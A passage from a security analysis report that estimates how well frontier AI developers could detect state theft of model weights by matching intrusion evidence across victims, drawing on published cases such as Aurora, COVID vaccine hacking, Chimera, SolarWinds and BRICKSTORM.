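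A supplier with thousands of customers can do this far more easily than any one customer. In *Targeted Attacks Detection with SPuNge*, Balduzzi, Ciangaglini and McArdle of the security company Trend Micro similarly grouped threat data from users' machines to find possible targeted attacks. Both approaches work only if something repeats. A single email to a single engineer passes the first filter because it is rare, but analysts then have nothing to group it with.

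Measurements of how far one campaign spreads are harder to find than accounts of famous cases. Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues (2012) noted in *Industrial Espionage and Targeted Attacks* that most earlier reports had analyzed particular incidents. Such reports are a biased sample for this report's question because they cover attacks that somebody noticed, and often ones whose traces led to other victims.

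In *Targeted Threat Index* (2014), Hardy, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues avoided some of this bias by asking ten human-rights and media groups to forward the suspicious emails they received. Eight of the ten worked on China or Tibet. The researchers collected 817 emails dating from October 2009 to December 2013 and examined the attachments by hand.

One campaign sent three of the groups the same remote-control program, which the researchers named IEXPL0RE. At one group the program arrived in emails that seemed to come from personal friends, at another with a story about a fire in a Chinese apartment tower, and at the third inside a video of a speech by the Dalai Lama. *Communities @ Risk*, a longer report on the same study, dates the first of these emails to August 3, 2010 and reports that the researchers discovered the campaign by analysing the three attacks.

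The groups would have found nothing in common if they had compared only senders and subject lines, because the match was in the attachments. Similarly, frontier developers who compare only the names of false recruiters might find no matches even when the same actor has approached all of them, so someone at each company must analyze the malware.

Hardy and colleagues could see only the emails that people chose to forward. One Tibetan group sent 365 and another sent two, a difference that reflects the groups' willingness to report as much as the attackers' interest in them. The campaign is good evidence that one actor targeted three organisations, but the researchers could not check whether attacks succeeded, so it does not establish that the actor broke into any of them.

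*A Look at Targeted Attacks Through the Lense of an NGO* (Le Blond, Uritesc and colleagues, 2014) studied malicious emails that two members of one activist group had received over four years. Although this collection was much smaller, it revealed the widest targeting in these studies. According to SecurityWeek, the same messages went to 724 addresses at 108 organisations.

Le Blond and colleagues linked over a quarter of the malware to actors already known for attacking political and industrial organisations and Tibetan groups. This share is probably the closest thing to a measurement of reuse by state-type actors. It could be too low, because it misses links to actors nobody had yet reported, or too high, because different actors use the same popular malware, which may create false links. Hardy and colleagues found that Gh0st RAT, an old remote-control program, was still common because so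 many attackers liked it.

A larger study suggests that reuse has geographical limits. Le Blond, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *A Broad View of the Ecosystem of Socially Engineered Exploit Documents*, searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, an antivirus testing service. They found 3,815 documents that contained malware or a decoy, a harmless document that opens to distract the victim while the malware installs. From 1,430 meaningful decoys, they inferred that the attacks targeted two ethnic groups and 12 countries. They found most malware families in only one country, and most of the others within one region.

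An actor that keeps one set of tools for American technology companies and another for Asian ministries might still use the first set at every American lab. The labs would then learn a lot from each other, though little from the ministries. A malware family is also a very broad category, so two victims can be infected with malware from the same family without sharing any domain or file.

Translators judged that 459 of the decoys, or 32%, were probably documents that attackers had stolen from earlier victims and then used to deceive related ones. Of the 237 decoys aimed at Uyghurs, 207 mentioned the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, and were probably stolen. If an engineer at Birch received a meeting invitation containing text from a private Alder document, Birch would have evidence that somebody had entered Alder's systems, whereas most linking traits show only that the same actor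 was interested in both companies.

VirusTotal's data have their own bias, because people rarely upload secret documents to a service that gives copies to security companies. The researchers expect their sample to overrepresent activists and individuals. A frontier developer would presumably hesitate to upload a suspicious file that contained internal plans.

The World Uyghur Congress, whose emails Le Blond and colleagues studied in 2014, was still a target eleven years later. Citizen Lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025) describes how senior members received emails in March 2025 that delivered an altered version of a Uyghur-language program. The delivery method was highly customised, but Citizen Lab recognised a familiar pattern in which attackers turn software and websites that support persecuted cultures against their users. An actor can make every file new and still repeat a habit like this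 one, but an analyst has to recognise it because no automatic search will.

### Why two observers' lists rarely match

Security companies sell lists of indicators of compromise, often with the name of the actor that uses each one. If actors reuse their domains and files widely, two companies that track the same actor should list many of the same indicators. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid services and found almost no overlap, even for actors that both tracked.

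One explanation is that each company sees only a small part of what the actor does. Suppose an actor uses the same 2,000 domains against every company, and two companies each happen to find 100 of them. Each company then knows 5% of the domains, so on average only five of the domains on one company's list will also be on the other's.

The other explanation is that actors reuse little from one victim to the next. Suppose instead that the actor uses ten different domains against each of 200 victims and never reuses a domain. If each company protects ten of these victims, and no victim uses both companies, each company will again list 100 domains. The two lists will have no domains in common, even though both companies have seen everything that happened to their customers.

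Either case would produce almost the same two lists, but the remedies differ. If each observer sees an independent 5% of a common set of domains, 20 observers together will find about 64% of it, so pooling helps a great deal. If every victim has its own domains, the domains one observer finds won't help the others search. Frontier developers would then do better to compare the attackers' habits and the documents stolen.

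The studies of activists support the first explanation, at least for everyday spying, because the same malware turned up at several organisations once somebody compared it. Katti and colleagues also warn that their data may miss some shared attacks because the networks used different rules for raising alerts. The VirusTotal study gives some support to the second explanation across regions.

Having two companies monitor the same victims would be a good way to separate the two explanations. If their lists still differed, the companies' limited view would have to be part of the reason. If the lists matched for the same victims but not for different ones, the actor would be the more likely cause.

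Under either explanation, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 30% chance that the actor is in its network, and that if the actor is there, Alder's list has a 5% chance of producing a match. If Birch searches and finds nothing, the chance that the actor is there falls only to about 29%.

### From activists to frontier developers

A network in Katti and colleagues' data got most of the available benefit from a handful of partners, so the small size of the industry is a weaker objection than it seems. But those partners were facing noisy attackers. Under the simulation's rules, four quiet lookups like Birch's would never have prompted a network to consult its partners. Frontier developers would need a much lower threshold for consulting each other, which Melis and colleagues' results suggest would cause many false alarms.

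The attackers in the logs moved so fast that their victims had to exchange data within minutes. Developers may have more time, because someone slowly copying terabytes of weights could stay in their systems for weeks or months. Two security teams could then compare records by hand, if they still have them.

The largest difference is how well the victims could defend themselves. Most of the ten groups in Hardy and colleagues' study had fewer than 20 employees, and six relied on volunteers or on staff with some technical skill for computer support. The attackers put much more effort into persuasive emails than into malware. Among the five groups that reported the most, no malware scored above 1.5 on a scale of technical sophistication from 1 to 2. Engin Kirda, who worked on the 2014 study of activists' emails, told Dark Reading in *Cyberspies Target Chinese Ethnic Group* that the attackers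 had used no previously unknown software flaws. Old tools still worked, so the attackers had little reason to build new ones.

A frontier developer would stop many of those old tools, so the "over a quarter" figure from the activists' emails is probably too high for the tools a state would use inside a lab. If we still set r to 0.25 and keep the other numbers from the earlier example, Birch has about a 16% chance of learning of its intrusion when there are five victims, compared with 10% when it is the only one.

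The figure may be more realistic for first approaches, such as a recruiter's message or an infected attachment. Most of these fail, so an actor has to make many of them and reuse some of the material. Frontier developers are therefore more likely to find matches in the attempts their employees ignored than in the malware that got through.

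## Past state campaigns against small industries

We can compare this expectation with past campaigns in which a state sought the same kind of secret from a few rival companies. The best documented of these targeted technology companies, vaccine developers, chip makers and aircraft engine suppliers. In each case someone matched evidence from different targets, but often only after the attacker had taken what it wanted.

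### Google finds twenty other targets

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack from China on its corporate network. Google's blog post *A new approach to China* (January 12, 2010) says the attackers stole intellectual property. The New York Times later reported that this included code for the system that managed users' passwords. The attackers also wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, though Google believed they had seen only limited information from two accounts.

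While investigating the attack on its own systems, Google discovered within about four weeks that at least twenty other large companies were also targets, and it began notifying them.

Google did not explain in its post how it had linked the attacks. The New York Times reported that week that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected the attackers of using, and had seen evidence there of attacks on other companies. If the report is right, Google had much better evidence than an indicator of compromise, because a server used against many victims can directly reveal who they are, even if the victims have deleted their logs. This works only if the attacker runs several operations from one machine, and a state that wanted to keep its operations against AI labs separate could easily rent a server for each.

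In January Google described the other companies as "similarly targeted", and by March Google (2010) was calling them victims. Neither description establishes that the attackers broke into every company or stole from each one. Google reported a theft only from itself, and the match with the other attacks came too late to prevent it. The companies also worked in different fields, including finance, media and chemicals. The case is good evidence that one investigation can uncover attacks on many companies, but weaker evidence that one would do so among three or five rivals.

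### Vaccine developers in 2020

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine resembles frontier AI more closely. A few developers were ahead, several governments badly wanted their results, and those results would lose much of their value once vaccines were widely available.

On July 16, 2020, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in its *Advisory* (2020) that the group APT29 had been targeting vaccine organisations in Britain, Canada and the United States throughout the year. The British and Canadian agencies considered APT29 almost certainly part of Russia's intelligence services, and the US National Security Agency agreed.

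The agencies tied the activity to two custom programs, WellMess and WellMail. BleepingComputer quotes the warning's description of the certificates that the programs used for encrypted connections. Certificates in both programs had the same identifier, 0102030406. These identifiers normally differ between certificates, so a match is informative, but it isn't conclusive because the number looks like a placeholder that other programmers might also have typed. The WellMess certificates also gave their country as "Tunis", which is a city, and a search for both oddities would produce far fewer false matches. Defenders could also search the internet for servers that used such a certificate and find the actor's machines before they appeared in any victim's logs.

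Japan's computer emergency response team publicly described WellMess in July 2018, according to BleepingComputer, and Kaspersky's *NCSC report on APT group CozyBear* (2020) says the company's researchers had spent months tracking the servers that controlled it. A vaccine developer could therefore have searched for WellMess two years before the July 2020 warning. However, nobody had publicly connected the program to APT29 until that warning, so the developer had little reason to pick it out from thousands of others.

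The NCSC's public summary does not give the number of victims and describes theft only as the group's likely intention. BleepingComputer reports that the group installed its custom programs after gaining access to a network, so the agencies presumably knew of some break-ins. There is no public information on whether the group took any vaccine research from those networks.

Four months later, Microsoft described a similar pattern in *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020). It reported that three state groups, one from Russia and two from North Korea, had targeted seven companies in five countries that were working on vaccines and treatments. The Russian group tried huge numbers of passwords. One North Korean group posed as recruiters and sent fake job descriptions, and the other pretended to represent the World Health Organization.

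Microsoft does not say which group targeted which companies, but with three groups and seven companies, at least one group must have targeted three or more. Microsoft could see the attacks on all seven because they used its products, so none of them had to tell a rival anything. Those products blocked most of the attacks. Microsoft notified all seven companies and offered help where attacks had succeeded. This is probably the best outcome among these cases, since most of the targets were warned before they had lost anything.

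Later that month, suspected North Korean hackers tried to break into AstraZeneca, then one of the three leading vaccine developers. They posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and WhatsApp and sent staff job descriptions containing malicious code, according to Reuters' *Suspected North Korean hackers targeted Covid vaccine maker AstraZeneca*. They targeted a "broad set of people", including staff working on COVID-19, and apparently failed to get in.

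Within days, Reuters' *North Korea-linked hackers targeted J&J, Novavax in hunt for COVID research* (2020) reported more targets. Four people who had investigated the attacks said that hackers had targeted at least nine health organisations since September, using domains that imitated the organisations' login pages. According to Fierce Pharma, The Wall Street Journal dated the first attempts to August and also named three South Korean drugmakers as targets. The Journal's sources thought that one group was responsible.

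Some of the evidence that identified the hackers came from outside the drug industry. Reuters' sources linked the AstraZeneca approaches to a campaign that had previously targeted defence companies and media organisations, based on the tools and techniques used. Separately, the security company Cybereason tied new spyware to Kimsuky, a North Korean group, partly because the spyware shared an internet address with a program the group had used against US think tanks. The group's targets included vaccine developers, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea attempted to hack into COVID-19 vaccine developers data* (2020).

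In the AstraZeneca case, some of the fake recruiters' accounts had Russian email addresses, which one of Reuters' sources thought might be an attempt to mislead investigators. Russian groups were also pursuing vaccine research then, so an analyst who relied on the addresses could easily have wrongly blamed one of them.

The vaccine cases suggest that a state would not always build new tools to steal a valuable secret. The hackers who approached AstraZeneca had switched from defence and media targets within weeks and kept using the same methods. A state that wanted frontier weights quickly might do the same. But nearly all the detailed evidence here concerns first approaches, most of which failed. If another group broke into a vaccine developer's systems with tools it had never used before, the intrusion would not appear in any of these reports.

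### Chip makers and an airline

Chip designs have more in common with model weights, because a thief usually has to get inside a company and copy files.

In 2018 and 2019, the Taiwanese security company CyCraft discovered attacks on several chip makers in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park. It attributed them to a single group, which it named Chimera and suspected was based in China. The group sought chip designs, software development kits and source code. CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report* (2020) describes two of the victims in detail without naming them.

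One of these companies noticed suspicious activity while upgrading its network and asked CyCraft for help in November 2019. The intruders had been in the network for more than 13 months, since October 7, 2018, and had compromised 24 machines. The investigation started so late that CyCraft could not determine how they got in.

The other company was already paying CyCraft to monitor its systems, and CyCraft found malicious activity there from December 9 and 10, 2019. Over those two days, the intruders had reached 15 machines and put stolen data into archives, ready to send out.

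Two days is very fast for these cases, but a frontier developer that had not limited its outgoing traffic could lose its weights in that time.

CyCraft's strongest evidence linking the intrusions was a copy of RAR, a common file-compression program. The copy dated from 2006 and differed from the original by one byte. CyCraft did not know the reason for the change, but it gave the file a different fingerprint from normal copies of RAR. CyCraft found this altered copy in every case it investigated. The intruders at both companies also installed custom malware that let them log in with their own password while employees' real passwords kept working.

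The group's network traffic was much less useful. Many of its control servers were in Google's cloud, which made them hard to tell apart from legitimate services. VirusTotal had no information about one of the group's programs on the day CyCraft found it, so a company that searched only for known malware would have missed it.

Monitoring exposed the short intrusion, and the victim's own staff noticed the long one. Matching evidence did not uncover either, but it established that one group was probably behind both. CyCraft also found the group's remote-control program at other chip makers, in some cases perhaps by searching for traits it already knew.

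#### How an airline exposed NXP

Chimera was also inside the network of NXP, a large chip maker based in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, from late 2017 to early 2020. The Dutch newspaper NRC revealed this in 2023. The intrusion was discovered through the airline Transavia, as van Gerven explains in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*.

Transavia noticed a hack of its reservation systems in autumn 2019. The security company Fox-IT investigated and found connections involving NXP's internet addresses. Two summaries of NRC's reporting differ on the direction of these connections. According to van Gerven, they came from NXP, while according to Computable, the hackers connected from Transavia's systems to addresses in Eindhoven. Either way, one victim's network appeared in the evidence from another. NXP told investors that it became aware of the compromise in January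 2020, a little over two years after the intruders entered.

The hackers made a basic mistake by connecting two victims directly, which let Fox-IT see that something was wrong at NXP without having to recognise their malware or working habits. A more careful group would have put a rented server between the two companies, and NXP might have remained unaware for much longer.

Seven chip makers in Taiwan were also victims around the same time, by NRC's count, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*. But the evidence that alerted NXP came from an airline, where the group was stealing passenger data, presumably for a different purpose. Frontier developers would miss a connection like this if they exchanged evidence only with each other.

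CyCraft later compared its own evidence with Fox-IT's. Its *Threat Attribution* reports three identical file fingerprints, and both companies' file lists include the altered RAR program. Of the 67 techniques CyCraft compared, 42 were the same. None of the domains matched exactly, although Fox-IT had listed domain names among the similarities.

If CyCraft had sent NXP everything it knew in November 2019, a search for the altered RAR program might have exposed the intruders at once, but a search for the domains CyCraft knew about would probably have found nothing. A developer that shares only domains and addresses, the easiest traits to collect, could therefore leave out the one that would reveal an intrusion. Even a successful search would have come about two years too late to keep the intruders out.

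CyCraft had high confidence that the hackers Fox-IT investigated were Chimera, while Fox-IT and its parent company had moderate confidence that one group was responsible for their own cases, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*. But CyCraft warns that Chinese groups share tools, and two of its three matching files were programs that other hackers could easily have used. The third, a tool for sending data to cloud storage, was therefore stronger evidence.

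It is still unclear what the hackers took from NXP. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* reports, following NRC, that they took chip designs. Van Gerven writes that large amounts of data left the network, but that it is unclear which designs or software the data included. NXP said in its annual report for 2019 that it did not believe it had suffered material damage, though it was still working out what data the hackers had compromised. A frontier developer in NXP's position might know that intruders had been in its network for two years and still be unable to determine whether they had taken its weights.

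Taiwan's chip industry has remained a target. In July 2025, the email security company Proofpoint reported that three groups aligned with China had sent phishing emails to Taiwanese chip companies, their suppliers and investment analysts who follow the industry. One group posed as graduate students looking for jobs. It sometimes used a custom program that Proofpoint had seen another Chinese group use, but Proofpoint tracked the two separately because other parts of their operations differed. The emails are evidence that the groups targeted the industry, but not that they stole anything. They also suggest that if two frontier developers were both approached from China, different groups may have been responsible.

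### Aircraft engines and recruited employees

In October 2018, US prosecutors charged ten people over a hacking campaign against companies that made aircraft engines and parts. They alleged that officers in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security directed the hacking from January 2010 to May 2015. The main aim was to steal the technology of an airliner engine that a French manufacturer was developing with a US company. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a similar engine at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. Aviation Today (2018) reported 13 targets. Prosecutors had not yet proved the charges.

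Different suppliers make different parts of an engine, so a state that wants to build the whole engine has good reason to steal secrets from several of them. This gives investigators more chances to match one theft to another. An AI developer holds a model's complete weights, so a thief who steals them has no need to go on to the developer's suppliers.

The security company CrowdStrike publicly linked two of the targets in February 2014. In 2012, attackers had put malicious code on the website of Capstone Turbine, a Los Angeles manufacturer, to infect visitors. They had since done the same with websites related to the French aerospace industry. Both attacks exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and CrowdStrike's *Sakula Reloaded* describes further similarities in tactics. The attackers had first hacked Capstone Turbine in January 2010, four years before anybody made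 the link public.

By then the campaign also had help from inside the French company. Prosecutors allege that Tian Xi, an employee at its office in Suzhou, China, received malware from an intelligence officer and installed it on a company computer on January 25, 2014. When an employee installs the malware, there is no phishing email or fake recruiter for other companies to recognise. But the malware still communicated with a domain outside the company, which investigators could trace.

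A month later, foreign law enforcement told the French company about the malware. Gu Gen, who headed IT and security at the Suzhou office, learned of the warning. According to the prosecutors, Gu was also working for the Chinese officers and told them about it the same day. The officers then had someone delete the domain that linked the malware to their account.

The deletion happened on February 26, one day after CrowdStrike published its findings, Security Affairs reports. CrowdStrike's post identified a domain used against the French company, and a Chinese officer named Xu later asked colleagues about it, according to Roll Call (2019). Prosecutors attribute the deletion to Gu's warning, though CrowdStrike's post may also have alarmed the officers.

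A frontier developer should preserve evidence before sharing it, because an actor can remove a trait that links incidents within hours. It should also be careful whom it tells, because the usual contact at another company is the person in charge of security, and in Suzhou that person was allegedly helping the thieves.

Making the link public did not end the campaign. In May 2015, 15 months after CrowdStrike's post, a parts maker in Oregon found the group's malware on its systems and removed it. The attackers may have changed their identifying traits by then, or the company may never have searched for the old ones.

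In this campaign, a correct malware match could also have led to a wrong conclusion. One of the accused hackers allegedly gave versions of the Capstone Turbine malware to a friend, who used them for personal gain against a San Diego technology company. Chinese intelligence was targeting the same company. An analyst who found the malware at both companies would have been right that the tools were related but could have mistaken the friend's crimes for espionage. The group also used the Winnti malware family, according to Dark Reading, and CyCraft found Winnti in the Taiwanese chip cases. An analyst relying on Winnti alone could therefore have linked the two campaigns, though nobody has shown that one group ran both.

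The full extent of the operation became clear only when US prosecutors brought several cases between August 2017 and October 2018. They separately charged a malware developer, an intelligence officer, a General Electric employee, a US Army reservist and the ten people accused of the hacking campaign. CrowdStrike then read the cases together and concluded that the hacking and recruitment were part of one coordinated effort, Computerworld reports. None of the 13 companies could have discovered this from its own logs, because much of the evidence concerned meetings and payments that took place outside their networks.

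### Comparing the cases

The table treats NXP separately from the Taiwanese chip makers because the match came from a different kind of victim.

| Targets | What the actor wanted | Linking trait | Who saw it | Time from entry to discovery | Match before or after loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and at least 20 other companies | Source code and activists' emails | Reportedly, evidence on an attacker's server | Google | Not published | After, at Google |
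| Vaccine developers in three countries (APT29) | Vaccine research | Custom malware and its certificates | British, Canadian and US agencies | Not published | Not published |
| Seven companies working on vaccines and treatments (three groups) | Probably research data | Login attempts and false identities | Microsoft | Most attacks failed | Mostly before |
| AstraZeneca and other drugmakers (North Korea) | Vaccine research | Tools, techniques and imitation login pages | Investigators who spoke to the press | No known entry at AstraZeneca | Before, at AstraZeneca |
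| Seven Taiwanese chip makers | Chip designs and source code | Altered RAR program and custom malware | CyCraft | About two days at one company, 13 months at another | After, at the second company |
| NXP | Chip designs | Connections between NXP and Transavia | Fox-IT | Just over two years | After |
| 13 companies connected with aircraft engines | Engine technology | Infected websites, exploits and a domain | CrowdStrike and law enforcement | Four years from entry at Capstone Turbine to the public link | Probably after, at Capstone Turbine |

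The early matches involved outside approaches, such as password guessing and fake recruiters. When an actor had spent months inside a company, the match came late, usually after the actor had taken data. This supports the expectation that frontier developers will learn most from each other about targeting, less about entry, and least about theft.

Even after a late match, NXP could remove the intruders and protect its next designs, and a frontier developer could do the same for its next model. But the developer would need old records to discover what had happened to its current model. Duo's *Attackers Eyeing Cloud Platforms* reports that Chimera stayed in one victim's network for as long as three years. A lab that keeps its logs for 30 days would have lost almost all the evidence of an intrusion that long.

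Google was the only victim that identified its fellow targets itself. The other matches came from governments, a software supplier or security companies that could see several victims at once. In none of these cases did one chip maker or vaccine developer warn another. Such warnings may have happened privately, but the formula's assumption that a discovery reaches the other victims 80% of the time looks high if it depends on competitors contacting each other.

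Searching for traits seen in another victim's intrusion also exposed fewer intrusions than the word "campaign" suggests. Of the four Chimera victims whose discoveries are described in public accounts, two noticed the intrusion themselves, one found it through paid monitoring, and only NXP learned of it through another victim. Most of the other matches in the table helped investigators identify who was behind an intrusion they had already detected, which is useful but does not replace a lab's own detection.

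### The campaigns nobody discovered

The table includes only campaigns for which somebody matched evidence from different targets and somebody made it public, so matching succeeded in 100% of them by construction. These cases prove that matching can work in a small industry, but we cannot use them to estimate how often it fails.

Tool reuse could be much more common among publicly known campaigns than among all campaigns. Suppose states run 100 campaigns against small industries, reusing tools across victims in 20 of them and building new tools for each victim in the other 80. If half of the campaigns with reused tools become public, but only 5% of the others do, the known campaigns will include ten with reuse and four without. Reuse will then appear in 71% of known campaigns, even though its true share is 20%.

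The discovery times have a similar bias, because the table can include only intrusions that somebody discovered. NXP's intrusion ended after just over two years because of an investigation at an airline. An undiscovered intrusion that began in the same month and is still going on would have lasted about nine years by now, but it wouldn't be in the table. Thirteen months and two years are therefore typical only of discovered intrusions, and intrusions in general may last much longer.

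Some successful matches between victims are also missing from the public record. NXP told investors in early 2020 about a compromise of "certain of our systems" but mentioned neither Chimera nor Transavia. The public learned that the breach at one had exposed the breach at the other only through NRC's reporting more than three years later. Intelligence agencies have presumably made other matches that they never published. But people who know about a successful match may eventually talk, whereas the thief may be the only one who knows about a missed one.

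Evidence from the attackers' side would reduce the bias. The computer in Taiwan reportedly held traces of attacks on many companies, whether or not those companies had noticed. If four of the twenty companies that Google notified had already known, this would suggest that a victim of that campaign had about a 20% chance of noticing on its own. Nobody has published the real number. Even a complete count would describe only an actor that ran many operations from one machine, not a state that used a different machine for every victim.

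## State operations built so that victims have little in common

NXP learned of its intruders because they had connected its network directly to another victim's. More careful state hackers avoid even small links between victims. Defenders have described at least three operations in which the attackers made new tools and addresses for each victim. These operations are the strongest evidence that one actor could enter several frontier developers without leaving traces that the developers could match. But defenders did discover all three operations, and some traits stayed the same from victim to victim.

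### ProjectSauron

In September 2015, the security company Kaspersky noticed strange network traffic at a client. The traffic led to an unknown program that could read people's passwords, running on a server that managed the network's accounts. Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron* reports that the company then found more than 30 infected organisations in Russia, Iran and Rwanda, including government bodies, militaries and research centres. The attackers had been active since at least June 2011.

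The attackers built almost all of their main implants, the programs that keep their access to a machine, separately for each target, with different file names, sizes and dates. They also used separate domains and servers for each victim and never reused them. Kaspersky believes they had studied how earlier state operations were discovered and had learned not to reuse addresses and tools. It published indicators of compromise mainly as examples and warned that checking for them would be of little use.

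Yet Kaspersky started with one client and went on to identify more than 30 affected organisations. It probably found them by searching for similar code, since it also published search rules based on small similarities and oddities in the attackers' programs. A team that needs 30 versions of a program will usually alter an existing one rather than write each from scratch. The attackers had also written parts of their programs in Lua, a language rarely used in malware, and had left the name "Sauron" in the code.

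Symantec found the same malware at a different victim after its software flagged a file for suspicious behaviour and the customer sent in a copy. Symantec's *Strider* counts 36 infected computers in seven organisations, in Russia, China, Sweden and Belgium. Russia is the only country where both companies listed victims, so each probably saw a different part of the operation. The code was recognisably the same, even if the companies' lists of domains had nothing in common.

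Shared internet addresses may also have linked some of the victims. Kaspersky collected 28 domains that it thought might belong to the operation, and they led to only 11 addresses. If two domains at one address served different victims, even this actor left a connection that a search could find, though Kaspersky does not report one.

The attackers' interests also stayed the same. At many victims, they looked for the keys and settings of an uncommon program that the organisations used to encrypt their communications. An interest in model weights would be much less distinctive, because every weight thief has it. Birch could use it to decide where to look for an intruder, but not to determine whether the same intruder had broken into Alder.

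### The later stages of the SolarWinds attack

In 2020, suspected Russian state hackers hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a product of the US software company SolarWinds. According to SecurityWeek, thousands of organisations received the update, and the attackers chose a few hundred of them for further intrusion.

Every victim received the backdoor in the same update, so it linked all of them once somebody had found it. The tools the attackers installed later had much less in common. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) reports that the attackers typically prepared a separate implant for each machine, and that no two of the implants Microsoft examined used the same domain. They also varied the names of their log files and the passwords on archives of stolen data. This separation was stricter than ProjectSauron's, because two infected machines in the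 same company could have as little in common as machines in different companies.

Microsoft thought the attackers left their victims with little in common partly to stop the victims from sharing useful intelligence with each other. It called this an "incredible effort" that other attackers do not normally make. If Microsoft was right, at least one state has already tried to keep its attacks from being linked across victims.

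The attackers also kept the backdoor separate from the later implants, so that finding an implant would not lead a company to the backdoor. Microsoft discovered how they moved from one to the other by looking at the order of events. On most machines, the backdoor contacted its usual domain and little else happened. On a handful, this contact was soon followed by connections to unfamiliar domains. The sequence was the same even though the unfamiliar domains differed. Microsoft could search for this sequence only because it already knew about the backdoor and could see many customers' machines.

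The attackers left some patterns in the way they varied their tools. The implants came from Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing product that criminals and spies also use, and each contained a different identifying number. Microsoft noticed that all of these numbers began with 3 in hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen possible digits. It printed eight examples, and eight random numbers would all start with the same digit only about once in 270 million tries. Each example is four decimal digits stored as text, and computers store every such digit under a code that begins with 3. The attackers had probably generated four random digits for each implant without noticing that this made every identifying number start the same way.

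A victim with only one implant could not have seen this pattern. Seeing it required comparing several implants, though they might all have come from the same company.

FireEye, a security company that the attackers had breached, found one of the later tools, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Releases New Info on SolarWinds Attack Chain*. A victim whose business is investigating intrusions is much more likely than most to find a tool that no other victim has seen. Frontier developers have good security staff, but they would need to be about as good as FireEye at finding such tools to rely on the same kind of discovery.

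### BRICKSTORM

The most recent of the three cases is also the most relevant to AI companies. From March 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a series of intrusions at US technology companies, law firms, software providers and outsourcing companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the intrusions to suspected Chinese groups, whose main backdoor in the operation was BRICKSTORM. The intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days.

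The attackers had access for long enough to copy two terabytes of weights twice at one megabit per second, and for longer than the lead a stolen model would probably give the thief. In many cases the victims had already deleted the logs that might have shown how the attackers got in.

Mandiant found no domain or malware file that the attackers had used against more than one victim. Its chief technology officer called the main group the "most prevalent adversary in the US" in recent years, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025). A state can evidently avoid reusing domains and files even when it targets many victims at once.

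The attackers' route through each network changed much less. They favoured firewalls and other network equipment that cannot run normal security software, and they consistently targeted the VMware servers that control a company's virtual machines. They read the email of important people, including, in some cases, software developers and system administrators. In several cases they logged in to internal code repositories with employees' credentials and downloaded the contents.

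Search rules based on the backdoor's code have worked best for finding it. Yoder and colleagues know of several customers who found it by running such rules over their backups. The attackers had already removed it from some victims' systems, but copies remained in the backups. Google presumably wrote the rules from files it had recovered at earlier victims. If so, this was cross-victim correlation, and it worked even though the actor had not reused any known file.

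US and Canadian agencies collected 11 samples of the BRICKSTORM backdoor from victims. CISA, NSA and Cyber Centre's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) lists an ordinary fingerprint for each sample and a "fuzzy" one, which changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. Two of the samples have different ordinary fingerprints, but their fuzzy fingerprints differ by a single character. A lab that searched for one file's ordinary fingerprint would have missed the other file, but would have found it by comparing fuzzy fingerprints. The agencies do not say whether these two samples came from different victims, so the difference may show only how the attackers vary their files within one network.

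The attackers can defeat this method too. Two of the last three samples were written in a different programming language from the first eight, and the agencies issued new search rules for all three. An actor that rewrites its program between attacking Alder and attacking Birch may leave no shared code for a rule to match.

A state operation would find it harder to hide a shared point of entry. The Hacker News (2026) describes a victim of the BRICKSTORM backdoor that removed the attackers, who then returned with stolen administrator credentials. Investigators found that the attackers had also breached the company that managed the victim's IT at around the same time, and had probably used it to reach the victim. The backdoor on that company's firewall was a different version, so a search for the file found on the victim's systems would probably have missed it. In a separate case, CISA, NSA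 and Cyber Centre found that attackers had used an IT management company's account to reach the victim's VMware server. That intrusion lasted from April 2024 until at least September 2025.

### Which traits a lab can search for

Some traits remained common across victims in these operations, but not everyone can look for each one. The table starts with the traits that are easiest to search for.

| Linking trait | Example | Who can look for it | Main weakness |
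|---|---|---|---|
| Domains and exact files | Each SolarWinds implant's own domain | Any lab, automatically | A careful actor uses them only once |
| Similar code | ProjectSauron and BRICKSTORM | Any lab that has the rules and has kept backups | The actor can rewrite the program |
| Types of system entered | Firewalls and VMware servers in BRICKSTORM | Any lab, but an analyst must check the results | Other actors choose the same systems |
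| Order of actions | The backdoor's contact followed by new domains in SolarWinds | An analyst with detailed logs from several victims | Logs may be missing |
| Habits in varying tools | Numbers that begin with 3 in SolarWinds | An analyst with several implants | One implant shows nothing |

Once an analyst has found a pattern, other companies can search for it automatically. Companies could search for numbers beginning with 3 only after Microsoft had compared several implants. Someone therefore needs to see evidence from two victims in enough detail to notice the attacker's habit, and can then give every lab a rule for detecting it. The labs don't all need permanent access to each other's records.

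This gives the labs some control over r, the chance of a reused and searchable trait. Against BRICKSTORM, r was close to zero for a lab that searched only for domains and exact files. If searching for similar code and habits raised r from 0.05 to 0.3, an invented figure, Birch's chance of learning of its intrusion with five victims would rise from 11% to about 17%. That is a useful improvement, but Birch would still miss the intruder most of the time.

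Searches for behaviour also produce more false matches. Mandiant wrote guidance on detecting email theft by APT29, the Russian group that targeted vaccine research. Yoder and colleagues recommend that guidance because many other groups now use the same techniques. A lab that matched intruders only by how they read email could easily mistake a Chinese group for a Russian one.

### Contractors who reuse their tools

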